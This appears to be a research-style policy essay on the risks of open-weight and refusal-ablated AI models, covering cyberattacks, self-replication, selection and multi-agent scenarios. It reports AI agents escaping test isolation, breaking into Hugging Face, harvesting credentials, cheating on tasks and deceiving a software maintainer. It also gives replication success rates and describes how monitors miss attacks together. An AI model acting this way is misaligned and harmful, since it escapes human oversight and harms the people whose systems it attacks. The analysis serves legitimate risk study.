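| One a decade | 0.01 | 99% |

The 39 days without an attack traced to the model are strong evidence against an immediate wave of attacks. They are very weak evidence against a rate of one attack a year, and almost no evidence about a catastrophe that might happen once in a decade. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, they rule out only rates above about 28 attacks a year. If investigators could trace only one attack in ten to the model, that limit would be about 280.

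A steady rate is also a generous assumption, because the first month after a release is likely to have fewer reported incidents than later months. Attackers need time to set up a new model and learn what it can do, and victims need time to notice an intrusion and decide whether to report it.

Defenders also had a head start in September that they would not have had in April. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If fixing some of these vulnerabilities prevented attacks in September, then the month was quiet partly because Mythos Preview had been kept closed, and it doesn't show that publishing the weights in April would have been just as harmless.

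### Black October

Three weeks later, Lambert returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). By then so many critical vulnerabilities had come to light that people were calling the month "Black October". Emergency security teams were under strain, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions of dollars.

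Lambert largely stood by his argument but wrote that he was "nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" understated the turbulence for people who weren't expecting any, and that he should have given more credit to those in AI safety who had discussed the danger in measured terms. He still thinks finding a flaw is only one step in a longer process. For instance, an attacker with a working browser exploit also has to get people to visit the page that contains it.

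These events weaken his claim that little had changed, but they don't show that open models were responsible. Defenders disclose vulnerabilities to get them fixed, so a rise in disclosures could come from defenders using closed models. Lambert notes that cryptocurrency exchanges suffered large thefts long before GLM-5.3. To connect the events with derivatives, investigators would need evidence of which models the attackers used.

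The October incidents were, at worst, expensive disruptions, far short of what Bostrom means by devastation. They support the view that AI is making cyberattacks more frequent. A catastrophe would need either a much more destructive ability or many attacks that disable essential services at once.

### What defenders and researchers gain

Open models also prevent some harm, which an estimate of the risk has to subtract. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) gives several reasons to expect defenders to gain more than attackers from new hacking abilities. Defenders far outnumber attackers and have more computing power. They also control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means, which limits how much a model can help them.

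He also points out that AI tools for deceiving people had been widely available for a few years without transforming how attackers work. This is useful evidence about how slowly criminals adopt new methods. But his observation dates from July 2026, before the release of GLM-5.3, and having AI write a convincing message is a much smaller change than having AI build an exploit.

One of Saxe's two articles defends wide access, and the other calls GLM-5.2 an emergency. These positions are consistent if attackers will get open models anyway, because restrictions would then mostly hold back defenders. Lawfare similarly calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to strengthen their defences instead. This argument is strongest for abilities that are already public. It gives less reason to release new abilities early, when a few months' delay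 would let defenders fix flaws first.

The benefits also depend on which organisations use the models. A large software company can scan its code with AI every night, while a small hospital facing the same attackers may leave old software running for years. If well-resourced organisations improve their security quickly and others don't, attacks could become less common overall but still do more damage to the people least able to recover.

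Open-weight models can help defenders and safety researchers. After an automated attack gave an intruder access to some of Hugging Face's data and credentials, the company tried to analyse the records with a commercial model, which refused on safety grounds. It instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so it never had to send sensitive records to another company. AISI notes that some safety research, including work by one of its own teams, needs access to a model's weights.

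Most of these benefits come from open weights rather than from removing refusals, since the GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used was an ordinary open model. Uncensored derivatives help mainly when a model refuses legitimate work, as some do with security research or criminal evidence. A hosting company could meet part of that need by checking who its customers are and giving approved ones a model that refuses less often. But this would not have suited Hugging Face, which needed to keep its records on its own machines.

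## Judging scenarios in which the models act on their own

Besides human misuse, a catastrophe could come from models that do serious harm without anyone asking for it. A model with its safeguards removed obeys everybody, which is, if anything, the opposite of having aims of its own.

In an intermediate case, which we call overreach, a model sticks to its assigned task but pursues it by means its operator never allowed. This happened repeatedly in 2026. A taxi driver who drives on the pavement to reach the airport on time is overreaching, but she is still going where the passenger asked.

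Researchers have described at least four ways AI systems could cause catastrophic harm without human direction. Uncensored derivatives meet some of the conditions that each one assumes.

### Copies that keep themselves running

In the first scenario, AI agents (models connected to software that lets them act over many steps) copy themselves onto new machines, find the resources to keep running, and evade shutdown. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, called this "rogue replication" in November 2024.

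| Premise | Do derivatives supply it? | Observation that would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can get hold of its own weights | Yes, they are public | None needed |
| The model tries to spread | Only if someone tells it to | A derivative that sets up copies elsewhere during ordinary work |
| It can take over new machines and run there | In part, in easy tests | Success against defended machines |
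| Copies appear faster than people remove them | No | A population that lasts for months and replaces its losses |
| The copies do large-scale harm | No | Damage traced to the copies and not to a person directing them |

Scores on tests of the third premise have risen quickly. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan et al., 2025) reported the first complete self-replication, in which the model already had access to the machine it was copying itself to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) required the models to break into the target machine first. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters produced a working copy in 33 percent of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, which had to copy a Qwen model because it had no access to its own weights, reached 81 percent, compared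 with 6 percent for Opus 4, a model nine months older.

In a separate demonstration, a single prompt led to a chain of three successive copies on machines in different countries, in under three hours.

Refusals made a real difference in these tests. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs and succeeded in 9 of the other 47, which is 19 percent of the runs it attempted and 7 percent of all runs. If a refusal-ablated version did equally well on the runs that the original refused, its overall success rate would be more than twice as high. Removing safeguards would therefore help a person who wants to release such a program, but it would not give the model a reason to start one itself.

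A population of copies grows only if each copy leaves, on average, more than one working successor before someone shuts it down. That average is the number of attempts per copy multiplied by the success rate. A copy therefore needs just over three attempts at a success rate of 33 percent, and about 17 at 6 percent, the rate for the largest Qwen model at the third step of a chain. The target machines each had one easy flaw and no defences, so real networks would require many more attempts, and each attempt could lead to the copy's detection.

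Model size is another obstacle. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would create a lot of suspicious traffic, experts told Live Science (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*). Small derivatives would be easier to move, but they are less capable. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests that left out some security steps (Reuters, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026). Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to complete the process, Reuters adds. Anthropic thinks small models may be only months from copying themselves onto cheap household devices. Critics object that the experiments didn't show self-replication because the model controlling the process ran elsewhere (The Dispute Index,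 *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026).

Researchers from Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere have also built a prototype virus that uses open-weight models and runs on the computing power of the machines it infects (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 467*). The technical premise of these scenarios is therefore getting easier to satisfy.

The second premise has much less support. Air and colleagues' models replicated because they were prompted to. Air and colleagues cite one study in which over half of the tested models attempted to replicate under operational pressure, and another in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights after learning that they would be replaced. Researchers designed the situations in both studies. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI had seen no evidence of spontaneous replication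 attempts by December 2025, even though success in its replication tests had risen from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years.

### Selection by download

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. In this scenario, nobody has to give a model bad aims, because competition favours models that have them.

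His main example is competition between companies. An AI agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law". Companies that use the first agent therefore do better, and their rivals copy them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" broadly, for any trait that expands AIs' influence at people's expense, so a system can be selfish without intending anything.

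| Premise | Do derivatives supply it? | Observation that would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions vary | Yes, at least in compliance and some side effects | None needed |
| Copies inherit their parents' traits | Yes, through the weights | None needed |
| Some versions leave more copies than others | Yes, by a wide margin | None needed |
| Selfish traits lead to more copies | No | Higher download or reuse rates for models with such traits, after allowing for size, source model and compliance |
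| Selection continues over many generations | Barely | Long lines of descent that survive the arrival of new source models |

Derivatives thus meet the textbook conditions for evolution, but people do the copying. The process is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection, so which derivatives spread depends on what users want. The download figures suggest that users favour models that come from a well-known account, install easily through Ollama, and run on an ordinary computer. Presumably they also want a model that complies. If a derivative ignored its user to pursue its own project, it would fail to do what people downloaded it for, and most users would delete it.

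Download selection therefore works against independent aims that users can see. It does little about traits they can't see, and such traits can spread by accident. A result from evolutionary theory, the Price equation, describes how. If copying is exact,

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with the number of copies ÷ average number of copies

Suppose half of all derivatives are highly compliant and leave three copies each, while the other half leave one. A hidden fault affects 12 percent of the compliant models and 4 percent of the rest, or 8 percent overall. In the next generation, the fault affects 10 percent, although no user wanted it. Its share would have stayed the same if it had been equally common in both groups. Links between habits, like those that Hahm and colleagues created, could produce this kind of correlation, but nobody has looked for such a correlation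 among published derivatives.

Hendrycks emphasises that the number of generations matters more than elapsed time. This weakens the case for selection among derivatives, because their lines of descent are usually short. When a developer releases a better source model, makers start again from it and abandon most of the changes built up on the old one. The developer's choices then matter more than anything selected since the last release.

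Self-copying wouldn't automatically restore evolution either. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) points out that a model that copies its own weight file makes a perfect copy, which gives selection no variation to act on. He built tiny language models that reproduce with errors and found that selection could improve them. But selection tends to reduce the error rate, and a language model, unlike any organism, can reduce its own to zero. Hintze also describes, but didn't test, a model that copies its weights and fine-tunes the copy on a text collection that it inherits and varies. This resembles what makers of derivatives already do by hand.

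### Gradual loss of human influence

The third scenario does not require a rogue system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. In the United States, wages have made up around 60 percent of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI does most of the work, most income no longer goes to workers, and businesses have less reason to produce what workers want. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits likewise has less reason to listen to its citizens.

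| Claim | Do derivatives support it? | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Society's main systems broadly serve people, but not automatically | They are irrelevant to it | Comparisons across history |
| These systems serve people partly because they depend on human work and thought | They are irrelevant to it | Worse treatment of citizens where states depend on them less |
| AI that replaces this work weakens people's influence | Barely | A lasting fall in labour's share of income, followed by a loss of political influence |
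| AI pursues harmful incentives more effectively than people do | Partly | Organisations replacing staff who object with models that don't |
| Failures in one system make others worse | They are irrelevant to it | AI-rich companies rewriting the rules that restrain them |
| People permanently lose the power to command resources or influence events | No | Repeated failure to reverse the earlier changes |

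Removing refusals adds much only to the fourth claim. Abusive institutions have always needed people to carry out their orders, and some refuse. A model that declines certain orders preserves a little of this protection, and an uncensored derivative removes it. However, a government or large company that wanted obedient models could commission its own, so it wouldn't depend on what hobbyists publish.

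The rest of the argument is about ordinary AI products that work well with their safeguards in place. The applications that 10a Labs found have about seven GitHub stars each and are nowhere near replacing the workforce. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even perfect alignment of every individual system wouldn't be enough, because the pressure comes from competition between the organisations that use them. Critch reached much the same conclusion about his automated companies.

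The main dispute is over whether people would notice and respond in time. Kulveit and colleagues think that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the politics and culture that might otherwise stop them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of their account and a similar one, objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Counting derivatives can't establish whether people would respond in time or whether progress will continue uninterrupted.

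### Dangerous ability from many weaker agents

Safety tests usually examine one model at a time, so they would miss the fourth scenario, in which a group can do things that none of its members can do alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) suggests that human-level general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of weaker agents with complementary skills. The agents might form something like a company, or trade in a market where prices coordinate them.

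| Premise | Do derivatives supply it? | Observation that would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Many agents run at the same time | Unknown, since counts cover files | A census of running copies connected to tools |
| The agents have complementary skills | In part, through specialised fine-tunes | Different derivatives succeeding at different parts of a task |
| They have a way to coordinate | No | Derivatives with different owners dividing up work |
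| The group can do dangerous things that no member can | No | A group beating its best member with the same total computing power |

The last observation has to include the limit on computing power because a large group gets many attempts. If one agent succeeds at a task 4 percent of the time, at least one of 100 independent agents will succeed about 98 percent of the time, without any cooperation. A group shows an ability of its own only if it beats that figure or solves a task that every member always fails.

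An incident in July 2026 showed that agents can coordinate without permission. During tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to their test. Greenblatt (2026), whose organisation investigated the incident with METR, reports that about 1,200 agents shared an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents dividing up the work, trading expertise and pooling computing power from separate test runs, though they also got in each other's way.

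This supports the coordination premise but doesn't fit a distributed risk model neatly. One internal research model produced most of the activity, so the group consisted largely of copies with the same weights, working on related tasks inside one company. That fits the unified model's "copies acting as one" at least as well as it fits a patchwork of different systems. Derivatives on private computers have no such shared workplace, though any public website where agents can post could serve as one.

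Groups of models can also be dangerous because they fail to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that when Anthropic gave three copies of one Claude model competing tasks on shared software, the copies attacked each other with self-replicating malware. The copies had identical dispositions, so incompatible instructions from owners would be enough to cause conflict among derivatives, even if their weights differed little.

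### The autonomous incidents involved developers' own models

The prominent incidents of 2026 did not involve uncontrolled derivatives, which suggests that these derivatives are not the main source of autonomous danger. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking exercises that were wrongly connected to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations during UK government tests in July. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reports a further case involving OpenAI's agents.

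This is good evidence that advanced models inside well-resourced organisations currently pose the more serious autonomous risk, because they are more capable, run for longer, and can reach valuable systems. METR's risk report of May 2026 took seriously the possibility of small rogue deployments inside AI companies, as Wiblin explains.

However, the absence of derivatives from this record is less informative than it looks, because almost nobody monitors them. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. OpenAI also has extensive logs, but its security team took until 19 July to uncover activity that another team had partly noticed in late May. No one keeps comparable records for models on private computers.

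AISI's figures provide much less evidence about models other than the best-known ones. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. Five other models had no incidents in a combined 44 runs. If the runs were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 percent.

Almost everything in these incidents was overreach. In Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), the security researcher Alan Woodward said of OpenAI's agent, "It's not gone rogue," and "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically." Anthropic likewise found no goals beyond the assigned tasks. But Woodward spoke in July, and OpenAI's investigation later found that some of its agents had stopped working on their own tasks and begun collecting passwords and access for the group, which complicates his verdict.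 This is far from a plan to disempower humanity, but it shows that agents can drift from an assigned goal to one they pick up from each other.

Derivatives could inherit the tendency to overreach from their source models. OpenAI traced its agents' behaviour partly to training that rewarded cheating and partly to tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Developers of open-weight models train them on difficult tasks in similar ways. Z.ai had to look for cheating and try to prevent it while training GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

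Safeguards around the model also matter. In a later test, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary software and system prompt. Private copies of an open-weight model lack such protection unless the owner adds it. So the worrying case is a derivative of a model that overreaches, running in an agent with broad permissions and no monitoring. Removing its refusals would be one of several contributing factors.

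Newer models don't reliably behave better. In Anthropic's simulation of its worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. But in September 2026 AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI expects open models to reach the capabilities of its July agents soon. If they do, we would learn more about the danger of models acting on their own by testing source models for overreach before publication than by counting uncensored versions afterwards.

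### Harmful instructions from other agents

Removing refusals might make autonomous incidents worse by making an agent easier for other agents to recruit. At Hugging Face, one agent paused because it recognised that running code on the company's systems was unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" on a shared board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and continued. Other agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left. A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

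The agents that left were doing something much like refusing. If refusal ablation also suppresses this response when a harmful request comes from another agent, fewer agents would leave a group of ablated models.

However, an agent can also check whether the sender of an instruction has any authority. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes protections that separate trusted text, such as the owner's instructions, from untrusted text that the agent reads while working. A model could stop refusing harmful requests and still ignore instructions from strangers. The paper also shows that planted text can exploit an agent's caution by tricking it into refusing legitimate work. Ablation might make a model less vulnerable to that trick.

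No published test appears to separate the loss of a model's moral objections from a general increase in obedience, but one would be simple to design. Researchers could give a source model and its refusal-ablated version three kinds of instruction: a harmful one from the user, a harmful one from another agent, and a harmless but unauthorised one from another agent. If ablation increased compliance with only the harmful instructions, it would have removed the moral objection and left the check on authority intact. If compliance with the unauthorised instruction also rose, ablation would have made the model more obedient to anyone who writes to it.

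A model's ability also limits the danger in these scenarios. *Willing but Unable* (2026) studied Qwen coding models before and after refusal ablation and found that compliance after ablation depended on the model's size. A small derivative might accept another agent's harmful instruction and then fail to carry it out.

### Whether many systems would check one another

Distributed control could also make AI safer. If many systems have different owners and aims, one that behaves badly has to get past all the others, which makes the takeover in the unified model harder. For example, Hugging Face used Z.ai's model to respond to the July attack after a model from a leading US lab refused to help, Fortune (2026) reported. The programmer Simon Willison sees the incident as strong evidence that unequal access to models hurts defenders.

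In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that policy should aim at resilience, meaning society's ability to limit damage and recover from it, instead of restricting who may have powerful models. They say that restrictions are hard to enforce as models become cheaper to train, and that restricting access concentrates AI in a few companies whose failures then affect everyone.

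Having many AI systems adds protection only to the extent that they miss different attacks. Suppose five AI monitors watch for an attack and each misses it 20 percent of the time. If their misses are independent, all five miss it about 0.03 percent of the time. If half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all five miss it about 10 percent of the time, and adding more monitors barely helps. Uncensored derivatives come from only about five effective families, and Kim and colleagues found that even models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes. A thousand derivatives would therefore provide much less protection than a thousand independent systems.

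Monitors also have to be capable enough to notice and stop what they are watching. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent at finding software flaws, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8 percent. It scored 54.4 percent at turning flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.0 percent for Mythos 5. That balance is fairly good for defenders, who mostly need to find and repair flaws. But GLM-5.3 is too large for nearly all home computers, and the small derivatives that most people can run would add little to a defence against the strongest closed models.

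A balance of power among AI systems would not necessarily protect people. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, as in Critch's, competition between many systems displaces people. Rival systems could keep each other from dominating while all of them became less dependent on people.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument survives these objections better than the idea that AI systems will police each other, because resilience includes defences other than AI models. In the worst of AISI's cases, an agent invented several people to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The human maintainer refused, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI warns that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly prevented harm, so projects that rely on a single tired volunteer would need stronger protection.
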